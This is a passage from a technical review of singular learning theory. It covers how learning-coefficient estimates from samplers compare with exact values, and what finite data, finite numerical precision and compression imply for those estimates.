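The exact results also assume a known true function that the model can represent. For a language model, the true function is the distribution of text, which nobody can write down and which the model presumably cannot match exactly. Without a known true function, we cannot expand the population loss around a minimum, and that expansion determines λ. We also cannot add up values for separate blocks, for the same reason that refined LLCs do not add up.

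### Sampling in networks of up to 100 million parameters

Furman and Lau compared SGLD estimates with Aoyagi's formula on 545 deep linear networks. They chose the number of layers and the layer widths at random, and gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced to a random value. They generated the training data by passing random inputs through each network, without adding noise.

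| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Examples | SGLD steps | Step size | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 93 |
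| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 |

The sampler was tuned once for each network size, with a pull of γ = 1 and batches of 500, and the first 90 per cent of every chain was discarded. The estimates were close to the exact values at all six sizes. Some chains diverged, and limited computing time also reduced the number of the largest networks.

In that comparison, the sampler started at weights known to be perfect, which are never available in practice. Furman and Lau therefore also trained networks by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps and estimated λ at the resulting weights. The estimates stayed accurate, which eased Lau and colleagues' worry about using the same data both to find the minimum and to estimate λ there.

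This is the best evidence that the estimator can work in a very large parameter space. But the comparison is slightly indirect, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest exponent among all solutions, while the sampler measured the exponent at one solution. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but did not know whether they were.

The chains were also much longer than those used for most real networks. The formula for short chains in the previous section implies that a direction with curvature 0.1 reaches more than 99 per cent of its full contribution before recording starts in the largest linear networks, but only 24 per cent by the end of the chain in the ResNet18 experiments.

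Furman and Lau also tested a small ReLU network whose exact λ they did not know. They rescaled two neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, in a way that leaves the function and the true λ unchanged. The estimates also stayed the same, up to sampling error. However, they set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, so the result may not hold for a sampler that sets its step sizes automatically.

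### Which samplers did best

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared estimates with theoretical values that apply at the point being measured. Aoyagi's formula applies at what they call special solutions, where λ takes its minimum value. For generic solutions, they calculated the local value from the ranks of products of neighbouring matrices, using the description of the solution set in *Geometry of fibers*. That calculation is slow, so they tested generic solutions only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, while their tests of special solutions went up to 100 million.

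They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- SGLD with the preconditioning described earlier, known as RMSProp;
- an Adam-like version, which also uses a running average of past gradients;
- SGHMC, which gives the moving weights momentum;
- SGNHT, which adds a thermostat to control how fast they move.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was near zero, but for plain SGLD, many chains diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions were accurate over a wider range and varied less from network to network. They also ranked pairs of networks more accurately, which matters most when researchers compare checkpoints or models.

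Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because it is easier to tune. When its step size is too large, its estimates jump to values far above d/2, which λ cannot exceed, and the recorded loss shows large spikes. The Adam-like version gets worse gradually, with no obvious warning. On attention heads in a small language model, where no exact values exist, the RMSProp version also gave more consistent curves over training than plain SGLD.

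The errors depended on how degenerate the solution was. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at generic solutions but consistently low ones at special solutions. The RMSProp and Adam-like versions gave consistently high estimates at generic solutions. Estimates from all five samplers varied more at special solutions. So even with fixed settings, the estimates for two solutions can differ partly because the sampler's bias differs between them.

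### Measuring one direction at a time

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, avoids sampling by studying directions in which the Fisher matrix becomes degenerate at a minimum. If the excess loss grows as t^(2k) with the distance t moved along such a direction, k is the direction's order. Shirodkar proves that the Fisher matrix's value along the direction then grows as t^(2(k−1)). Plotting this value against t on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope 2(k − 1), which gives k. The direction's own exponent is 1/(2k). For the y direction of x² + y⁴, the slope is 2, so k = 2 and the exponent is 1/4.

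The first version of the method followed a network during training and needed each dead direction to line up with a single coordinate in every layer. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), Shirodkar removes both requirements and works from one saved checkpoint:

1. Find candidate directions from two matrices per layer, which describe how the layer's inputs and its output gradients vary.
2. Move the weights away from the checkpoint along a candidate direction, and calculate the Fisher value at a series of distances.
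3. Fit a slope over the range where the points follow a power law, and convert it to k.

If the value stays at zero, the direction is a symmetry of the network and has no order. For a transformer block with GELU units, the theoretical prediction is k = 2. The method measured 1.95, while scanning along a single coordinate gave 1.26. A dead unit with squared ReLU activation gave 3 and a five-layer linear network gave 5, both as predicted.

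Shirodkar notes that the usual sampler, by contrast, has to be tuned for each model and returns a single number that does not show where in the network the degeneracy lies.

The order of one direction is not enough to determine the LLC, which also depends on how the sets of minima meet. For the loss a²b², moving both weights together gives t⁴, so k = 2 and the direction's exponent is 1/4, but λ is 1/2 where the two lines of minima cross. When Shirodkar could list all the sets of minima, the orders combined to give Aoyagi's exact values. Listing them is often impossible in trained networks, and ordinary optimisers can leave the dead directions without a clear order. Sampling still gives a single total, so Shirodkar regards the two methods as complementary.

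### From linear to nonlinear networks

The linear tests show that SGLD can handle high dimensions, exactly flat directions and losses that grow faster than quadratically. They also give good reasons to prefer one sampler to another, and the attention-head experiment suggests that this preference carries over to nonlinear networks. They don't establish whether the estimates are accurate in those networks. Furman and Lau say that question can't be answered until mathematicians derive exact values for more networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that linear networks may not contain every kind of degeneracy.

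Linear networks have exact symmetries, so they cannot expose the error a sampler makes when a symmetry is only approximate. In Kühn and Rosenow's network, even the slightest nonlinearity raised λ from 30 to 220. With a weak enough nonlinearity, a sampler at any practical temperature would still return about 30. That estimate fairly describes the network at that tolerance, but the true λ is 220.

The new exact results make harder tests possible. Networks with one input and one hidden layer have nonlinear units and, in many cases, a known exponent. The two-parameter algorithm can supply any number of small singular models. Both kinds of model are much smaller than the linear networks, so for now the only large tests are on linear networks.

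## What happens with finite data and a finite tolerance

The exponent λ is a limit, but every measurement uses some particular tolerance. The quantity to compare with a measurement is the *finite-scale exponent*, the slope of log volume against log tolerance at that tolerance:

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε = ε V′(ε) / V(ε)

As ε goes to zero, λ(ε) tends to λ. At a larger tolerance it can be higher or lower.

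A sampler measures an average of these slopes. For a chain at temperature T that samples correctly and stays in a fixed region, integration by parts shows that the average excess loss divided by T is

∫ λ(t) V(t) e^(−t/T) dt / ∫ V(t) e^(−t/T) dt

If the slope is roughly constant, the weight V(t)e^(−t/T) is largest near t = λT. The estimate λ̂ is therefore an average of the slope over tolerances around λ̂T. It equals the LLC only if the slope has already reached its small-tolerance limit at those tolerances.

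### A loss that is almost singular

For small δ > 0, the loss x² + δy² + y⁴ has a Hessian at the origin with eigenvalues 2 and 2δ. Both are positive, so the minimum is regular and λ = 1.

At tolerances well above δ², the low-loss region extends to about ε^(1/4) along y. There the term y⁴ is about ε, while δy² is only about δ√ε, which is much smaller. The region looks like that of x² + y⁴, and the exponent is close to 3/4. At tolerances well below δ², the quartic term is negligible, the region is an ellipse of area πε/√δ, and the exponent is close to 1. Measuring x in units of δ and y in units of √δ turns the loss into δ²(x² + y² + y⁴), so the slope depends only on the ratio ε/δ²:

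| ε/δ² | Finite-scale exponent |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |

With δ = 0.001, the change happens around a tolerance of one millionth. A dataset of 10,000 examples justifies a tolerance of order 0.0001, which would give an exponent of 0.77. With δ = 10⁻⁸, even 10¹⁴ examples would give the same exponent. So a regular loss can look singular at every tolerance the data justify.

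The example also shows that exact singularity is fragile, since any positive δ, however small, moves λ from 3/4 to 1. Dmitry Vaintrob made this point in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post that predates his *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*. Almost any small change to a singular loss removes the singularity, except for what exact symmetries of the architecture preserve. Such changes are common in real networks, for instance when sigmoid units approximate a polynomial without matching it exactly. Vaintrob therefore asks whether some singular loss is close enough to the true one to predict what happens over a useful range of tolerances. For x² + δy² + y⁴, the singular loss x² + y⁴ gives the right exponent everywhere above δ². Vaintrob's examples are meant to show that large networks often have no such approximation.

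### A network that learns to output zero

The most detailed example favours the theory on purpose, because its minimum is exactly singular. The network has one input, one output and 128 hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The network has 256 weights and no biases. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the target function is zero, and the loss is the average of f(x)².

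Any such function is a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree, chosen so that the average product of any two different ones is zero. If c_k is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k, scaled to have mean square 1, the loss is

c₁² + c₃² + c₅² + …

The even terms vanish because tanh is odd. Vaintrob calls the terms modes, and they shrink fast. With input weights between −1 and 1, c_k² falls roughly like e^(−π√k), which is about 10⁻⁷ at k = 25 and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 99. The rate comes from the point nearest the real line where tanh becomes infinite, at iπ/2. A lemma in *Barron Optimal Transport I* (2026) gives decay of the same form for tanh.

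This limits λ̂ in three steps.

1. With n examples the tolerance is of order 1/n. A mode that stays far below 1/n cannot push a setting out of the low-loss region, so only modes up to about k = (log n/π)² matter, and half of those are odd.
2. For fixed input weights, the loss is quadratic in the output weights, and each mode that matters adds at most one curved direction.
3. A curved direction contributes at most 1/2 to λ̂.

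Ignoring constant factors inside the logarithm, this gives

λ̂ ≤ (log n)² / (4π²)

The bound is about 5 for a million examples and about 19 for a trillion.

Vaintrob took the limiting value λ to be 64. If all 128 output weights are zero, the network outputs zero whatever its input weights are. These solutions constrain 128 directions, and λ is half that number. The bound reaches 64 only when n is about 7 × 10²¹. Vaintrob concludes that detecting the singularity would take more data than the observable universe could hold.

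Vaintrob also conjectured that λ̂ follows the bound up to a constant factor and so grows like (log n)². The free energy would then grow like (log n)³, whereas it is linear in log n in the asymptotic formula. Vaintrob ran a sampling experiment at a range of temperatures, and the plot of λ̂ against (log n)² was roughly a straight line. The losses were too small to measure with random inputs, so Vaintrob averaged over inputs by numerical integration. Vaintrob warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that the experiment could be flawed.

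The Hessian is still inadequate, because all its eigenvalues are zero at the origin, where all the weights are zero. Vaintrob instead proposes studying the volume itself, including widths that the exponent leaves out.

### The corrected limit

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, pointed out in a comment that the value 64 was wrong. Vaintrob accepted the correction and added that Watanabe had sent the same correction by email.

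A formula for the right value was already available. Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, restates an earlier exact result for tanh networks with one input. For one output, H hidden units and a true function of zero, let k be the largest whole number with k² ≤ H. Then

λ = (k(k + 1) + H) / (2(2k + 1))

With H = 128, k is 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. In general, λ is close to √H/2. Kurumadani's counting rule also gives 5.65 for H = 128. The power series of tanh contains the odd powers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first eleven add up to 121, and the remaining 7 of the 128 count as 7/23 of the next power, which is 23. The total is 11 + 7/23, or about 11.30, and λ is half of that.

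The local exponent is 64 at a typical solution with zero output weights, where the input weights are nonzero and all differ in size. At the origin it is 5.65, and λ for the whole space is the smallest local exponent. Muta and Imaizumi also use the zero function as a target, because setting the last hidden layer's outputs to zero produces many different solutions. This lets them compare local exponents at different parameter settings that compute the same function.

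The correction makes the 256-weight example much weaker, because the bound on λ̂ reaches 5.65 at about three million examples, which is a practical dataset size. The required number of examples, n, still grows quickly with width, because log n must be about π√2 · H^(1/4) for H hidden units. A network with 10,000 hidden units would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ examples. Vaintrob replied to Gerraty that the fundamental problem remains, and this calculation supports that claim for wide tanh networks.

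The scaling behind Aoyagi's value also suggests that the limit is far away, even at 128 units. Suppose all the input weights have size s. Making s smaller reduces the available volume by a factor of s¹²⁸, but it also weakens the constraint from each power p in the series by a factor of s^p. The two effects balance when the powers that still constrain the weights add up to 128. This happens when the power 23 is just at the threshold, so s²³ is about √ε and s is about ε^(1/46). At a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴ the typical input weight has only halved, and it shrinks to a tenth only at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴⁶. At any practical tolerance, most low-loss settings are therefore far from the singular point that determines λ, whatever the value of λ̂.

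Gerraty objected to the post's further claim that the conclusion holds for any analytic activation function. A linear network with one input and one output computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_H b_H)x. It has only one mode, and λ is 1/2 for every width of two or more, so λ̂ can reach its limit with little data. Gerraty added that some ReLU networks also have exponents that do not depend on width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks. The argument therefore holds only if λ grows with width, as it does in tanh networks.

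Vaintrob expects the gap between theory and practice to widen for networks with more inputs, less regular data or more layers. Such changes make the modes messier but also tend to remove exact singularities. In a deep network, later layers can correct errors from earlier ones. Parameter settings far from any singularity can then reach a loss so low that no realistic dataset could distinguish them from singular minima. The post gives no calculation to support these expectations.

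### Modular addition and factorised matrices

The earlier post gives two examples of a different kind, in which singular learning theory and another theory predict different free energies.

One is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Researchers have used mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many parts with their average effect, to analyse networks that learn this task with squared-error loss. In this analysis, each hidden neuron's incoming weights are an independent sample from one fixed distribution. No single neuron is accurate, but the errors average out over many neurons, so the network's output is approximately right.

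The leading term of the free energy is then proportional to the number of neurons. The constant of proportionality is found by integrating over the weight distribution and is generally irrational, whereas a learning coefficient must be rational. The neurons' weights are spread over the whole distribution, so no small neighbourhood of a singular point accounts for the volume. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirm the predictions, which hold as long as the number of examples is below some exponential function of the number of neurons.

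This is stronger evidence than the zero-function example because it involves a task that networks learn and a rival theory that works. However, it applies to wide networks with squared-error loss, and mean-field theory is an approximation. In the later post, Vaintrob allows that singularities may matter for the low-dimensional structure that such networks develop, a small set of waves that they use to represent the numbers. On that view, the effect of singularities would be visible only after accounting for the bulk of the neurons.

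The other example is a pair of matrices whose product must equal a given matrix W. The volume of approximate solutions depends only on the singular values of W, which measure how strongly W stretches vectors in different directions. If some singular values are exactly zero, W has reduced rank and the solution set is singular. Aoyagi's formula for linear networks then gives λ.

Weight matrices from trained networks rarely have singular values of exactly zero. Vaintrob says most of them follow a power law, with the i-th value near i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the singular formula, one must choose a cutoff and treat smaller values as zero. This works if n is much larger than 1/s² for the smallest value s kept and much smaller than 1/s² for the largest value s dropped.

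With α = 0.4 and a cutoff after the thousandth value, n would have to be far above 251.2 and far below 251.4, which is impossible. Moving the cutoff does not help, because neighbouring values are always nearly equal. If the values instead dropped from 0.063 to 0.0001 at the cutoff, any n between several thousand and several million would satisfy both conditions. Vaintrob says that in the power-law case, the singular prediction gives the wrong power of n for the free energy.

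The post states this result without the full calculation. Vaintrob concedes that factorising a fixed matrix may be a poor model of how networks learn, and that the few large singular values outside the power law may matter most.

### The case for the asymptotic formula

Defenders of the theory reject the description of it as a theory of infinite data. In an online exchange with a sceptic, one of them pointed out that the population loss is an average over the data distribution, not a limit as the dataset grows. Most of the difficult mathematics in the theory deals with the difference between this average and the training loss on a finite dataset. Surprisingly, the shape of the population loss governs how well a model trained on a finite dataset generalises. Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples of this at ordinary dataset sizes.

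The other part, the asymptotic expansion of the free energy, does require n to grow. For any given n, the lower-order terms might be larger than the leading ones. The defender points out that the same is true of asymptotic formulas across mathematics and physics, which are still very successful. Stirling's formula for n!, for example, describes the limit of large n, but it is within 1 per cent of the true value at n = 10. The defender argues that finding where such a formula becomes accurate takes experiments as well as theory, and that it would be strange to rule the formula out in advance.

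The sceptic agreed that nothing rules it out in principle, and said the main question is whether the leading terms are larger than the rest in a network with far more parameters than it needs. The sceptic guessed that in most such cases Bayesian learning already prefers the right function before n is large enough for the leading terms to dominate, and was most confident of this for very wide networks. Besides running experiments, one can estimate the neglected terms or solve particular cases, as Vaintrob tries to do.

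The sceptic also raised a case that the theory handles awkwardly, in which learning keeps every parameter setting whose outputs match the labels to within a fixed precision and discards the rest. The loss is then constant in all directions around almost every solution, so the local exponent is zero there and cannot distinguish between solutions, although differences in volume still can.

The experiments so far partly support each side. Furman and Lau's estimates for linear networks matched the exact values with at most a million examples and up to about 100 million parameters, so high dimension alone does not make the limit unreachable. But their networks could represent the targets exactly, and many of the targets had exactly reduced rank. Vaintrob accepts that λ̂ measures a singularity for highly symmetric tasks on linear networks, some shallow quadratic networks, and models of around 20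 parameters, so the dispute is about whether it does so in other settings.

A direct test is to compute λ̂ at many temperatures. If the volume law holds, λ̂ stays flat over a wide range of nβ, apart from the slow correction due to the multiplicity. If λ̂ keeps rising with log(nβ), as in Vaintrob's experiment, the sampler has not reached the limit.

The variance of the loss offers a quicker check at a single temperature. The physicist's heat capacity, applied to learning with the number of examples as the inverse temperature, gives a measure called the *learning capacity*. If U is the average loss over the posterior, it is

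C = −n² dU/dn

For an idealised posterior built from the population loss, C equals n² times the variance of the loss, and it tends to λ in the limit. At finite n it is another effective count of parameters, which depends on how much data there is. With nβ in place of n, it is the quantity that the variance-based estimators measure. Differentiating the definition of λ̂ gives an exact relation between the two:

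dλ̂ / d log(nβ) = λ̂ − C

So the estimates from the average and from the variance agree only where λ̂ does not change with nβ. In Cai's digit classifiers after 100 epochs, the average gave 373 and the corrected variance gave 228. If the chains sampled their target distribution correctly, λ̂ was rising at a rate of 145 per factor of e in nβ, far from a plateau. This conclusion is tentative because the chains may not have converged.

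### Modes of text

In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) give a theory of what affects an estimate at a given temperature for language models. They represent the data as a matrix of continuation probabilities, with one column for each context and one row for each possible continuation. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes of different strengths, each of which pairs a group of contexts with a group of continuations. In the Pile, a large collection of text, one strong mode pairs contexts such as "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" with the word "to". Others pair opened brackets with closing ones.

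The simplest mode is a context with only one possible continuation, where that continuation never follows any other context. Its strength is the square root of how often the context occurs, so a pair that appears once in a million positions has strength 0.001. If we drop all modes below some cutoff and take the closest probability distribution that the remaining modes allow, we get an *effective* distribution that keeps the common patterns and loses the rare ones.

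Their main theorem says when an LLC estimate cannot distinguish the true distribution from the effective one. It compares two SGLD chains with the same random noise, one for each distribution. Let A bound the difference between the gradients of the two losses, and B the difference between the losses themselves. Let M bound how fast the gradient changes from place to place, and Q how fast the loss does. For a constant step size, and leaving out terms that vanish as the amount of data and the batch size grow, the two estimates differ by at most

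nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB

provided that M is below γ/(nβ) and the step size is not too large. For recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300. With those settings M must be below 30. If M and Q were both 10, the bound would be 5A + 20B, so A = 0.1 and B = 0.025 would guarantee a difference of at most 1.

Through the factor nβ, the temperature determines how small a difference in loss can affect the sampler. At a higher nβ, the same guarantee requires smaller values of A and B, which means keeping more of the rare modes. Much the same happens with the loss x² + δy² + y⁴. At a coarse tolerance the sampler responds to the simpler loss x² + y⁴, and the term δy² matters only at a finer tolerance.

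This could explain why LLC estimates for language models often look reasonable even though the trained weights are almost certainly not a minimum of the population loss. The weights may be close to a minimum of the effective loss, which contains only the patterns that the model has learned. Chen and Murfet say they have not fully settled the question. They assume that A and B are small, and argue that this is plausible because a model with limited capacity has little gradient towards patterns it can't yet learn.

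The condition on M also limits what we can conclude about λ from the theorem. It requires the curvature of the loss to stay below γ/(nβ) in every direction. For a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, when the full contribution would be 1/2. So the theorem covers only settings where the pull outweighs the loss in every direction, and in those settings the estimate is well below λ. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of M for large transformers. The largest eigenvalue reported for a small ResNet was about 150, which would violate the condition.

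When a commenter suggested this paper as an answer to the zero-function example, Vaintrob replied that it addresses a different issue. The paper simplifies the data but still explains the estimate by the geometry of the resulting loss. Vaintrob objects that this geometry may not account for the volume even when the loss is known exactly.

### The tolerances that researchers use

λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss during sampling, so dividing a published estimate by nβ gives that rise. The table shows the result for an estimate of 100.

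| Setting | nβ | Rise in loss if λ̂ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1/log n with a million examples | 72,000 | 0.0014 |
| Cai, test on the loss u² | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 4,600 | 0.022 |
| DevInterp, example code | 30 | 3.3 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 10 |

The values of nβ differ by a factor of more than 7,000. In a language model, the loss is measured in nats per token, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. At nβ = 10, an estimate of 100 would mean that the loss rose by 10 nats, so the sampled models had lost nearly all of the trained model's ability to predict text. An estimate of 1 would mean a modest rise of 0.1 nats. The same value of nβ can therefore be reasonable for a small component and much too low for a whole network.

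Chen and Murfet explain that researchers moved away from β = 1/log n because the sampler behaves better at other temperatures. They cite a theorem of Watanabe's that also allows β to be a constant multiple of 1/log n, but the theorem concerns the limit of large n with that multiple held fixed. If nβ is instead fixed at 10, the multiple shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the estimate to converge to λ. Chen and Murfet also note that researchers had done little to study how temperature affects transformer estimates, beyond choosing a setting that works.

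Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined how far the sampler travels in Pythia-1B, treating each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers separately. With a pull of the usual strength, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull, not the loss.

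They therefore set an explicit boundary around the settings that preserve the predictions and sampled inside it. They also calculated the quadratic part of the estimate at every temperature by putting the eigenvalues of each component's Fisher matrix into the formula for λ̂ under a quadratic loss. At high nβ, the formula gives half the number of constrained directions, which is the value the exponent should have. At low nβ, it gives approximately nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the eigenvalues. The estimate then measures total curvature, so a few very steep directions can outweigh many moderately steep ones.

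Comparing the sampled estimates with this quadratic formula on the same draws separates the effect of curvature from that of the higher-order terms that distinguish λ from the Hessian's rank. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues attribute the extra, quartic part mainly to samplers leaving the region where the predictions hold. A difference between an estimate and the formula is therefore not by itself evidence of a singularity at the trained weights, because it may come from weights far from the trained ones.

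## What finite numerical precision does, and what compression shows

A computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits, so the volume of a low-loss region becomes a count of grid points. This also means that the limit defining λ, in which the loss tolerance goes to zero, can't be reached. Rounding also offers a way to check λ̂, because a network in a large low-loss region should lose little performance when its weights are stored coarsely.

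### Counting points instead of measuring area

The table compares the predicted and actual numbers of low-loss points for the loss x² + y⁴ on a grid with spacing h = 0.001 in both directions (h here is a distance, not an eigenvalue). Each grid point represents an area of h², so the predicted number is about 3.5 ε^(3/4)/h².

| Tolerance ε | Area divided by h² | Grid points with loss < ε |
|---|---|---|
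| 10⁻⁴ | 3,496 | 3,409 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 111 | 63 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.5 | 19 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0035 | 1 |

At ε = h² = 10⁻⁶, a single grid step along x raises the loss to ε, so only points with x = 0 remain. Below that tolerance, the count depends only on y and falls roughly as ε^(1/4). At h⁴ = 10⁻¹² and below, only the minimum is left. The exponent 3/4 therefore describes the grid only at tolerances above about h². If the minimum lay halfway between two columns of the grid, no grid point would have a loss below h²/4.

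In a network, the directions stop contributing one at a time, starting with the sharpest, because a direction with curvature κ stops contributing at a tolerance of about κh²/2.

### Number formats and sampler steps

*Enhancing Low-Precision Sampling via Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) gives a simple example of an evenly spaced format. With eight bits, one for the sign, two for the whole part and five for the fraction, neighbouring numbers are 1/32 apart. Neural networks more often use floating-point formats, in which the gap grows with the size of the number:

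| Format | Significant binary digits | Gap near 0.02 | Gap near 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 0.0000000019 | 0.00000012 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 11 | 0.000015 | 0.00098 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 0.00012 | 0.0078 |

The gaps between floating-point numbers get smaller near zero, so counting floating-point settings does not measure volume. About 92 per cent of the positive 32-bit numbers below 1 are also below 1/1,024. Counting settings is like using a prior density that grows without bound near zero, which can change the exponent at minima where some weights are zero. Weighting each setting by the size of its gap restores ordinary volume.

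In 32-bit arithmetic, the gaps between representable weight values hardly affect a sampler. With the step size η that Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18, SGLD's noise has a scale of √η = 0.00045 per weight at each step, about 240,000 times the gap between values near 0.02. The precision of the loss is more limiting. Near a loss of 3, 32-bit values are about 0.00000024 apart, so a single evaluation cannot resolve a smaller tolerance. Ji and colleagues ran their models in 32-bit arithmetic but calculated the divergences between predictions in 64-bit.

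In bfloat16, the same noise is fewer than four gaps for a weight near 0.02. For a weight of 1.5, it is about a seventeenth of a gap, so ordinary rounding returns the weight to its starting value after practically every step. Rounding erases the gradient even more easily. In one of Ji and colleagues' runs with standard sampler settings, the gradient part of a typical update was about 0.0014 times the size of the noise, or roughly 0.000004 per weight. A program that rounded to bfloat16 after adding the gradient but before adding the noise would usually lose the gradient altogether.

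Stochastic rounding avoids part of this problem. It rounds at random to one of the two neighbouring representable numbers, with probabilities that make the average correct, but this adds variance of up to a quarter of the squared gap between them. *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) corrects for the added variance. When the intended noise has a variance above that maximum, the algorithm adds less Gaussian noise and the rounding supplies the rest.

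### From cell volume to bits per weight

Urdshals and colleagues connect the grid to λ by comparing two volumes. Rounding maps all the settings in a small cell to the same stored setting. A cubic cell of side h has volume h^d. If the low-loss region has volume V(ε), they take the coarsest acceptable grid to be the one with

h^d = V(ε)

Suppose every weight ranges over an interval of length 1 and V(ε) is simply ε^λ. Each weight then has 1/h possible values, and storing it takes

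log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits

For example, suppose a network has a million weights and λ = 100,000, and the tolerance is 1/1,024. The formula gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 bit per weight, or a million bits in total. A regular model of the same size has λ = 500,000 and needs five bits per weight.

The formula omits the constant c in the volume law. If the low-loss region were ten times narrower in every direction, each weight would need another 3.3 bits at every tolerance, but λ would not change.

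### A cell that does not fit

Safe rounding requires the cell to lie inside the low-loss region, which equal volume does not ensure. Urdshals and colleagues call the volume condition a surrogate for containment and present the argument as informal.

A loss of x² that does not depend on the second weight, y, shows the difference. With both weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁸, the low-loss region is a strip 0.0002 wide and 2 long, with area 0.0004. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.02, 100 times the strip's width. Rounding x to a grid of these cells can move it by 0.01 and raise the loss to 0.0001, which is 10,000 times the tolerance.

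The volume still gives the right total number of bits for a better code, which stores x to within the strip using 13.3 bits and uses none for y. This total matches λ log₂(1/ε) with λ = 1/2. A uniform grid fine enough for x also uses 13.3 bits for y.

If we shift the grid by a random amount, the expected number of grid points inside the region is exactly V(ε)/h^d, so a region with the volume of one cell contains one point on average. In the example, the strip usually contains none, because a column of the grid lands in it only once in 100 shifts, and then about 100 points land there together. Even when the region contains a grid point, that point may be far from the trained weights, so rounding each weight to its nearest value would miss it.

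For ordinary rounding, a different quantity matters. If the rounding errors behave like independent random numbers and the loss is quadratic, rounding raises the loss on average by

(h²/24) × (the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues)

With a grid spacing of 0.01 and Hessian eigenvalues that add up to 10,000, rounding the weights raises the loss by about 0.04. Halving the loss tolerance requires an extra half bit per weight, however many flat directions there are, whereas the volume formula implies only λ/d extra bits per weight.

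Compression methods can use fewer bits by choosing a better rounding scheme. Bernstein, Di Carlo and Schwab (2026), in *Soft Quantization*, report that many models tolerate 8-bit rounding with little loss of accuracy, but that coarser rounding usually requires calibration or careful placement of the allowed values. They also make networks easier to round by adding a short-range attraction between weights during training. So the number of bits a network needs under one scheme is only an upper limit on the number it needs under the best one.

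### A code with excess length λ log n

Urdshals and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not depend on rounding cells. It concerns the two-part code of minimum description length, which sends the model first and then the data. A code built from the true distribution would have the shortest average length, but the sender does not know that distribution. The excess over this ideal length is called the redundancy. The theorem states that there is a two-part code with redundancy

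R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity for the true distribution, and lengths are in nats. With a million examples, the leading term is about 1,990 bits when λ = 100. A regular model with 1,000 parameters has λ = 500, so its leading term is about 9,970 bits.

The proof builds the code as follows.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can produce is within a divergence of ε from one on the list.
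2. They give each distribution on the list a codeword of length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), where V(ε) is the volume of parameters that nearly reproduce it.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the codeword of its nearest neighbour on the list, and encodes the data with that neighbour.
4. They set ε to a constant divided by n. The best-fitting distribution is itself about 1/n away from the true one, so using its neighbour adds only a bounded number of bits to the data.
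5. The codeword then has length −log V(1/n) up to a bounded amount, and the volume law gives the redundancy stated above.

Step 5 needs care because the volume law applies around the true distribution, and the chosen distribution is only near it. To connect them, Urdshals and colleagues assume that every outcome has at least a fixed probability. Divergence then behaves much like squared distance, so the low-loss region around one distribution lies inside a slightly larger region around the other, and the volumes of the two regions have the same exponent.

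In a regular model, the code reduces to an ordinary grid with spacing of order 1/√n. Levine notes that this is about how precisely the data determine the best parameter.

The theorem assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly. Neither assumption holds well for text, though Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one example. The theorem also shows only that a suitable code exists. That code requires the sender and receiver to share a list of distributions that nobody could write out for a language model, so practical compression methods may produce much longer codes.

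### Compressing the Pythia models

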